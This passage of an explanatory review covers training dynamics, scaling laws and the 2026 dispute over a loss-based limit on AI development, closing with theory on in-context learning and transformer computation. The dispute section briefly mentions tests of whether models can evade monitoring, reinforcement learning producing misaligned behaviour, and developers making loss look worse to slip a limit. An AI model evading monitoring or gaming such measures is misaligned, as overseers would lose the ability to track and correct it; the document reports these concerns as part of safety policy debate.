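| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

All four models fit the training example perfectly. A large start gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and a small start approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which has only one nonzero coefficient. The last column shows the mean squared error on new inputs whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, assuming the true rule is 2.5 times the first input. If the true coefficients were (2, 1), the large start would do better. Woodworth and colleagues found that when only r of d inputs matter, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to r log d with a small start and proportional to d with a large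 one. They also found that the start may have to be exponentially small to get very close to the sparse solution, so experiments rarely reach that limit.

The large start is an example of lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network f is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. A small training step then changes the output on an input x in proportion to

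−Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training inputs and their correct outputs. K(x, xᵢ) is the dot product of the two gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) and ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), and theorists call it the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much correcting the answer on one input changes the answer on another. If K stays fixed during training, theorists can solve the equation and predict the network's average error on new data quite accurately.

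Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that lazy training depends on the scale of a network's output. Many theorists had first met it in extremely wide networks and attributed it to width. Suppose a network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor. Tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data, and because the weights barely move, the gradients that make up K barely change. They proved that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount inversely proportional to the factor. Width can have the same effect. In a very wide network, dividing the output by the square root of the width leads to lazy training, while dividing it by the width itself forces the weights to move much further, which is called rich training.

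Networks learn features only in rich training. Researchers disagree about what a feature is, but Simon and colleagues report agreement that, at minimum, the hidden neurons' responses to a given input must change during training. In the lazy limit, these responses do not change. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat's group in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three hidden neurons. With an output factor of 0.1, the 200 neurons grow and cluster around the directions of the three. With a factor of 30, they hardly move, even though the loss still falls.

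In image recognition, Chizat and colleagues found that ordinary convolutional networks did worse as training became lazier, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods. This is good evidence that the lazy theory misses much of what makes deep learning work. The theory may still be useful for language models after pretraining, since fine-tuning is nearly linear according to recent evidence cited by Simon and colleagues. Theorists have no comparable solution for pretraining. They can describe rich training exactly in toy problems with simple random inputs, but no one has yet combined these cases into a general theory.

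### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The usual example is a small transformer that learns modular arithmetic from part of the table. It soon gets every training example right but fails on the rest of the table, and its test accuracy rises sharply only after many more steps. This is hard to explain if training is purely lazy, because every change in the network's output is then a weighted sum of training errors, as in the equation above, and once those errors are gone the output stops changing on every input.

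The table above also shows how a network could grok by moving from lazy to rich training. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, can cause this move. In the two-coefficient model, shrinking at a rate λ is equivalent to replacing the starting value α with αe^(−λt), so the solution moves slowly down the table while the training error stays close to zero. With α = 10 and λ = 0.001, the model fits its training example almost at once, with a test error of 1.25. The test error is still 1.07 at t ≈ 2,300 but falls to 0.03 by t ≈ 4,600.

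*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that deep linear classifiers reach the rich solution from any starting scale, even without weight decay, if training goes on forever. The classification loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep moving after the classifier gets every training example right.

These calculations show that a move from lazy to rich training can produce grokking, but a delay alone does not prove that such a move occurred. Test accuracy can also lag in a purely linear model if some directions in the data train much more slowly than others. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring whether the kernel, or the hidden neurons' responses, changed during the delay. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) links grokking, memorisation and regularisation to changes in the singular values of the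 weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix acts in different directions. Matrices that come to act in only a few directions would parallel the shrinking second coefficient in the table, although a shared pattern does not show which change causes which.

Language models in pretraining seldom meet the conditions for grokking. They train on most passages about once, so there is no long period of training after they have fitted all the data. Something like grokking could still happen for a narrow skill with few examples, each repeated many times in the data, but it would be barely visible in the training loss over the whole corpus.

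### The edge of stability

The calculations so far assume very small steps, but real training uses large ones, and step size also affects which solution the network reaches. As the opening section showed, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges on a parabola if the curvature exceeds 2/η. A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest the sharpness. The parabola result suggests that engineers need to keep the sharpness well below 2/η.

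In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and collaborators found that training brings networks to this limit without any outside adjustment. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, computing the gradient on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness rose steadily to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above it, while the loss fluctuated but continued to fall over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.02 the sharpness settles near 100, and with 0.05 near 40.

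A model with two parameters shows why training does not diverge. Its loss is ½cx², where x is the position along the sharpest direction and c is the curvature, which training can also change. With η = 0.1, the limit on c is 20. If c is 21, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.1, so x changes sign and grows by 10%. But the loss has slope ½x² with respect to c, so each step also lowers c by 0.05x². Larger oscillations lower c faster, and once c is below 20, they shrink. In a real network, another effect raises the sharpness again, and together the two keep it near the limit.

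In 2025 Cohen and collaborators turned this into a description of the whole path, called a central flow. It leaves out the individual oscillations and follows their average. With one oscillating direction it reads

dθ/dt = −η (∇L(θ) + ½σ² ∇S(θ))

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness, and its strength is whatever it takes to stop S rising above 2/η. Simon and colleagues report that flows of this kind closely match the measured trajectories of realistic networks for several optimisers. They conclude that theorists now understand the learning rate in full-batch gradient descent, which sets a ceiling on curvature as well as a speed. Two runs with different learning rates can therefore end in different solutions even if both train for as long as they need.

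The result is less informative about which function the network learns. Curvature depends on how the weights represent a function, as the rescaling example in the previous section showed, so a ceiling on curvature does not by itself favour simple functions. No one has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The central flow describes training on the full dataset, but developers train language models on small batches, usually with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. Theorists have comparable results for random batches only in more specialised settings.

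### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

μP, the rule for scaling the learning rate with width, is the most useful practical result to come out of the distinction between lazy and rich training. It starts from a simple calculation about width. Consider a neuron with n inputs of ordinary size. At the start its weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Engineers therefore make the starting weights proportional to 1/√n. An update is different, because the gradient moves each weight in the direction that helps, so the contributions add up and the total grows as n. Adam moves every weight by about η whatever the width, so a step changes the neuron's input by an amount proportional to ηn.

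Under Adam, a hidden layer 16 times as wide changes 16 times as much at every step if the learning rate η stays the same. Dividing η by 16 cancels this increase. The exponent c in the opening section's formula, η = η₀ · widthᶜ, is therefore −1 for hidden layers under Adam. Other layers and optimisers have different exponents.

Greg Yang and collaborators examined the possible scalings and found that if training neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged, the scaling leads to one of two limits. The features stay frozen in one limit, as in lazy training, and evolve in the other. μP is the scaling that keeps them evolving at every width. Narrow and wide networks then train in much the same way, so the best η₀ for a narrow network is usually close to the best for a wide one.

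Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path of training almost unchanged under plain stochastic gradient descent. For adaptive optimisers, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. Both rules come from treating training as a continuous path with random noise and finding which changes keep the noise the same.

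Language models also grow in ways other than width. For depth, theorists have found two stable scalings, which divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by its square root. The two lead to different solutions in transformers, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which matters more. Attention heads, context length and the specialised subnetworks in mixture-of-experts models each have their own scaling limits. Some recent work suggests that a few statistics of the weights and activations converge quickly as width grows, which would explain why μP works at modest widths although its proof covers only infinite ones. Even when the transfer works perfectly, engineers can use it to choose a large model's learning rate but not to predict how the model will behave.

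### An optimiser with a predictable end point

Most theory in this area tries to explain the optimisers that engineers already use. De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, proposed a new one whose results would be easier to calculate, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD). Ordinary gradient descent with momentum behaves like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it comes to rest wherever friction stops it, perhaps in a poor local minimum. ECD has no friction. In the version that Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, describe, the ball becomes heavier as the loss falls:

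mass = (L − L₀)^(−k)

Here L₀ is a guess at the lowest achievable loss and k is a positive setting. The ball's energy, half its mass times its speed squared, stays constant, so the ball slows down as it gets heavier. It moves quickly where the loss is high and slowly where the loss is close to L₀, but it cannot stop at a local minimum with high loss.

If the motion is chaotic enough, the ball forgets where it started, and the chance of finding it at a particular setting θ of the d weights follows from a standard result in mechanics:

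p(θ) ∝ (L(θ) − L₀)^(−kd/2)

With k = 1 and d = 1,000, a setting whose loss is 1% closer to L₀ is about 150 times as probable. The chance of ending in a region also depends on its volume, which favours flat minima. If one minimum is four times as sharp as another in each of ten directions and otherwise the same, the sharper one has about a thousandth of the volume. De Luca and Silverstein checked predictions of this kind on artificial loss functions with several minima. *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (2025) later applied the method to data analysis in physics, to make results depend less on a network's random starting weights.

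The formula holds only after the motion has had time to mix, and De Luca and Silverstein give no general guarantee of how long that takes. They compare the worst case to a particle in a box with a tiny hole leading to a much larger space. The particle will eventually spend most of its time outside, but it may take extremely long to find the hole. They think this is too pessimistic for ECD, because the slope of the loss pushes the ball towards low ground, and they add random changes of direction to speed up mixing. The user must also supply L₀. If the guess is far too low, L − L₀ hardly varies between good and bad solutions, and the bias towards good ones weakens.

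ECD at first worked badly on transformers, which Silverstein and colleagues attribute to a symmetry in the attention heads. An attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens to use, compares lists of numbers called queries and keys. Rotating both together doesn't change the output. In mechanics, a symmetry of this kind produces a conserved quantity, here a sort of angular momentum. It diverts some of the fixed energy into useless rotation and hinders the mixing that the formula depends on. Silverstein and colleagues therefore add random numbers to the queries and to the values (the information a head passes on), and redraw these numbers for every batch, so that no rotation leaves the network unchanged.

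They tested the remedy on a 124-million-parameter model trained on 500 million tokens, with two random seeds for each optimiser. The lowest validation losses, measured on text held out of training, were:

| Optimiser | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

ECD thus came close to SOAP, a more complex optimiser that needs more memory. However, the activation function in these models, the fixed nonlinear function in each neuron, is less common in this architecture. With the more usual one, ECD reached a loss of about 3.17 without any remedy, and the remedy lowered it by only 0.03. The symmetry may still matter, but most of the benefit in the table depended on the less common activation function. The effect on a small set of logic puzzles was not statistically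 significant.

None of these transformer measurements tests the formula for the end points. Such a test would require many runs and a way to estimate how much volume different kinds of solution occupy. Silverstein is now working with Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test ECD at larger scale, in an AISI-funded project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one aim as steering training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The formula alone cannot do this, because it depends on θ only through the loss. If an aligned and a misaligned model have the same training loss, the chance of training producing each kind of behaviour depends on the volume of weight settings that give rise to it. Singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the loss, offers ways to estimate such volumes near a given solution, but nobody can yet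 calculate them for whole classes of behaviour in a large language model.

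## Why loss is predictable and abilities are less so

Nobody can calculate which solution a large training run will reach, but companies can forecast its loss before they pay for it. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It was less successful at predicting what GPT-4 could do.

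### The scaling law

The most widely used curve is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss on new text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: no model can be certain how a sentence beginning "My favourite colour is" will end. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having too little data. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to many training runs.

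Jordan Hoffmann and collaborators at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022, along with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators found problems with the fit and repeated it on data they reconstructed from the published charts. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so one can also work out how much more compute it would take to halve the reducible loss, if engineers divide the compute between N and D in the best way. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two fits give:

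| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents a and b | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| A/Nᵃ | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| B/Dᵇ | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

The predicted losses differ by only 2%, but the first fit attributes twice as much of the loss to a shortage of data.

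Leaving out E changes the outlook much more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and collaborators fitted the total loss without a floor and found that it fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. If the reducible loss fell that slowly, doubling the compute would cut it by 3.4%, and halving it would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Curves with and without a floor can look alike over a limited range, so a forecast of the loss at a few powers of ten more compute is much more reliable than an estimate of where the curve will level off.

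### Rival explanations of the power law

Several different mechanisms would produce a curve of this shape. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed one in 2020 that depends on the geometry of the data. If the inputs can vary in d independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring training examples takes 2^d times as many examples. A network that interpolates in straight lines between examples makes errors proportional to the square of that distance, so its squared error falls as D^(−4/d), where D is the number of examples. The exponent is 0.5 when d = 8 and 0.05 when d = 80, so the error falls more slowly when the data vary in more ways.

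Eric Michaud and collaborators suggested in 2023 that the power law comes from how often different skills are needed. They assume that a model learns separate skills, from the most commonly needed to the least, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s). Once the model has n skills, the loss from the skills it lacks is proportional to n^(−s). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent a equals s. The model can learn each skill suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, because the total combines thousands of small drops.

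A third proposal, from Yizhou Liu and collaborators in 2025, concerns superposition, in which a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap and interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If engineers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, and the exponent a would be about 1/3. Both fits in the table are close to that, though one matching number is weak evidence.

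These mechanisms could also operate together, and a straight line on a logarithmic plot hardly distinguishes between them. Researchers have difficulty measuring d for text, or listing a model's skills and counting how often each is needed, so they can often adjust these quantities to match the exponent they have already observed. A further complication is that models trained on random walks across networks of points also show power laws, even when the data have no obvious power law, a result that Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) cite in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

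### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues try to predict b from two properties of text, with no adjustable parameters. They consider models large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of data limits their performance.

The first property is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. A word affects the probabilities of the next few words strongly and of words a page later only weakly. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often every pair of tokens occurs n places apart with how often it would by chance, and take the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Its strength falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. Real correlations are therefore detectable only out to a distance n* at which the two are equal:

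(n*)^(−β) = D^(−1/2), so n* = D^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty that remains about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards a limit as n^(−γ). If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*, its reducible loss is just the extra uncertainty at that distance, (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives D^(−γ/(2β)), and therefore

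b = γ/(2β)

On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use words from further back.

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted b | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
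| Data needed to halve the reducible loss | about 42 times | about 140 times |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes 3.4 times as much data and removes 20% of the reducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on slices of each dataset and measured how the loss fell. On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction within the margins of error across all 8 points of the curve. On TinyStories, it agreed when the fit used up to 10 of the first 12 points.

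A more demanding test compares the learning curves for predictions made with exactly n tokens of context, one curve for each n. According to the theory, these are all the same curve at different scales, so they should coincide when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. The curves did coincide, and the match generally got worse when β or γ moved outside its measured range. One exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, where a lower β of 0.6 to 0.7 gave a visibly better match. The assumption about fast learning also held in tests with contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the loss due to poor use of nearby words fell faster than the overall loss.

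The theory depends more on neural networks than the formula suggests. Long contexts almost never repeat, so nobody can find γ by counting, and Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models. This is less of a problem because different kinds of model gave similar values, including one that isn't a transformer and one that only looks up matching passages. The correlations in WikiText also fade in two stages, and the team used only the first, which covers distances up to about 32 tokens.

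The most serious limit is that n* reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, in these experiments, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. If correlations fade at a different rate over longer distances, b should change. The theory also doesn't predict a, the exponent for model size, or the constants E and B. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep architectures to share the same b on the same text and to differ in B, so a better architecture would lower the curve without making it steeper. But they report that convolutional networks beat the predicted exponent in an artificial language, so a better exponent for real text may be possible.

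### From tokens to whole tasks

Even a complete theory of the scaling law would forecast only an average over tokens, while most tasks need many tokens to be right at once. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability:

| Accuracy per token | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

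A test that gives credit only for perfect answers would show almost no ability in the first model and a great deal in the last, even if accuracy per token rose steadily from one to the other.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. Jason Wei and collaborators used the term in 2022 for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic. If they were right, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement with size became gradual. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent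 abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

All-or-nothing scoring explains the shape of many curves, but it is often the right way to score. A program with one wrong token, for example, may not run. A smoother measure helps forecasters only if they know which one to follow before the ability appears. Some thresholds also seem to remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and collaborators found in 2024 that models of several sizes stayed near chance on some benchmarks until their pretraining loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved, even under continuous scores. The skills account is consistent with both observations, since individual abilities could arrive quickly while their sum changes slowly.

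Forecasts of abilities have a mixed record. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems from models with up to a thousand times less compute. Another test requires a model to judge a bet by the odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta first predicted the loss on the correct answers to a science test, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to older models. The forecast was slightly below the largest model's actual score. But Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found in 2025 that a simple trend described only 39% of the tasks they examined.

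Multiple-choice tests show why the second step can fail. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and each of the others less, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the right option 0.35 but one of the wrong ones 0.45. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, 1.05 instead of 1.20, but it answers incorrectly. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires knowing how probability moves among the wrong answers, which the scaling law doesn't describe.

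### The loss curves of 2026

Leading developers rarely published their models' losses before late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of each of the company's base models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

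OpenAI's curve has a sharp bend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant fraction, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. The faster fall must therefore have another cause, such as a larger jump in compute, better data or better methods.

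We cannot tell which from the chart, because it shows dates and not training compute, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. That would produce a bend without any lasting change in the rate of progress. This explanation is plausible, and the steeper line covers less than a year, which is too short to rule it out.

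The way OpenAI measured loss may explain part of the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, noting that recent models train with more emphasis on code, the kind of text OpenAI measured them on. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the bend is an artefact but mentions that the figures may not account for a change of tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. If tokens become 3% longer, equally good predictions give a loss per token about 3% higher. At a loss of 0.90, that is an increase of 0.027, more than a year's fall in loss on the old trend.

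### Similar loss, unequal ability

Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
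| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 also had large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught them to work through problems before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores lower than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of ability but does not set a maximum.

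The two measures also sped up at different times. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the change in abilities to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures, built from coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. When OpenAI's loss started to fall quickly in 2026, the ability indexes did not start rising faster. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a measure of single-token prediction would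 miss. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

### The dispute over a limit on loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a safety proposal. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss has an advantage over computing power here because it reflects improvements in method. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, so a limit on compute could miss much progress.

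Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. In the LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on ordinary text but may be as capable as any other. Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI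 Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

Ivanov also estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He fitted the ability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit on loss would therefore leave at least 52% of the pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which somewhat weakens Ord's objection to relying on code. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Under a real limit, companies would move staff and computing power into post-training,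 so the slowdown could be smaller than he estimates.

Kaplan would add three other measures: an ability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. Pachocki's proposal already allows for measurements besides loss, so they disagree mainly about how much loss should count. An ability score is closer to what regulators care about, but a company learns it only after training the model. With loss, small test runs can indicate whether a planned model would cross the limit while the company can still decide not to train it.

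## How models learn from a prompt, reason in steps and change under reinforcement learning

A language model is pretrained only to predict the next token. Yet it can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, solve harder problems when it writes out intermediate steps, and improve greatly at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. Theorists can explain a good deal of this in small models, but much less in large ones.

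### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning means getting better at a task from examples or other information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. If a prompt pairs Norway with Oslo and Japan with Tokyo and then mentions Kenya, a good model continues with Nairobi.

Researchers at Anthropic traced one source of this ability to a small circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, a page later, "Ada" again:

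1. In an early layer, an attention head passes information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Lovelace" now holds a record that the previous token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for positions with that record, and finds "Lovelace".
3. The later head copies "Lovelace" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit also works on random tokens, because it matches positions and ignores meaning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and collaborators measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Models with two or more layers gained most of this reduction in a short period early in training, when their induction heads formed. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the reduction, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found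 in 2025 that learning from examples depended mainly on other heads, which encode the task as a whole. Many of these heads had started as induction heads.

### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

Sang Michael Xie and collaborators suggested in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. A model that predicts many kinds of document has to infer the kind of document from its text, and examples in a prompt provide the same sort of evidence about a task. The model's prediction is then an average over possible tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the prompt.

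Another account treats the model as running a learning algorithm inside its layers. Suppose the prompt gives pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and asks for the y that goes with a new x. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error predicts

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without its usual softmax function can compute exactly this sum, using x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. Johannes von Oswald and collaborators pointed this out in 2022, and found that small transformers trained on such problems came close to this solution.

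The two accounts are compatible, since one describes the answer a model should reach and the other a way of computing it. Gradient descent may still be a poor description of how commercial models learn from a prompt. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi noted in 2023 that changing the order of the examples in the prompt often changes a language model's answer, whereas a gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result in any order.

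### How many tasks it takes

A model could also do well on its training prompts by memorising the tasks in them. For example, suppose a model is trained on only two rules, y = −x and y = 3x, and then gets a prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new input, x = 3. If the model only compares the two rules, it will choose y = 3x and predict 9. Ridge regression, a standard method that allows any slope but slightly favours small ones, predicts about 5.7, close to the correct 6.

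Allan Raventós and collaborators tested whether transformers memorise their training tasks or learn a method that also works on new ones. They trained models on regression problems with eight input dimensions and varied the number of distinct tasks from two to about a million. With few tasks, the models behaved as if they had memorised them and failed on new ones. Above roughly 16,000 tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and could handle new tasks. Memorising would still have given a slightly lower loss on the training tasks, so these models generalised because training had not reached the best solution for their training data.

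Yue Lu and collaborators derived a similar transition in 2025 for a simplified model with linear attention, where the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the input dimension. The threshold of 16,000 for eight dimensions is much higher, probably because a full transformer can memorise a far longer list. The same year, Daniel Wurgaft and collaborators explained why some models generalise at first and later return to memorising. They treat training as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. A general rule is simpler, but with enough training the memorised list's better fit outweighs its complexity. Their account closely predicted small transformers' outputs throughout training in three artificial settings. Applying it to a commercial model would require a list of the tasks in its training text, which nobody has.

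### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, however long it is, to predict the final order as its next token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2022 that transformers answering in this way can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, if the precision with which they store numbers grows only slowly with the length of the prompt. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with gates that count their inputs. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, tracking the cups through lists of any length is outside TC⁰, so these transformers can't do it.

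The limit is looser in practice, because a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows as the logarithm of the length of the input can solve all problems of this type. A model with dozens of layers could in principle track the cups through an enormous list of instructions. Other tasks, such as running an arbitrary computer program, have no known shortcut of this kind.

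Writing intermediate steps removes the limit on depth, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can pass information through up to 50,000 layers in sequence. For a prompt of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal's results are roughly:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
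| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | At least anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them by hand, but not that gradient descent would find them. Parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰, so one pass can be enough. But a model that uses only 19 of 20 bits does no better than chance, so training gets almost no signal until the model has the whole solution. If the model writes down a running answer after each bit, every step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that training on such steps makes parity much easier to learn.

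In another experiment from 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman replaced written reasoning with rows of meaningless dots. Small transformers solved some problems with the dots that they could not solve without them, but they learned to use the dots only from carefully designed training examples.

### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

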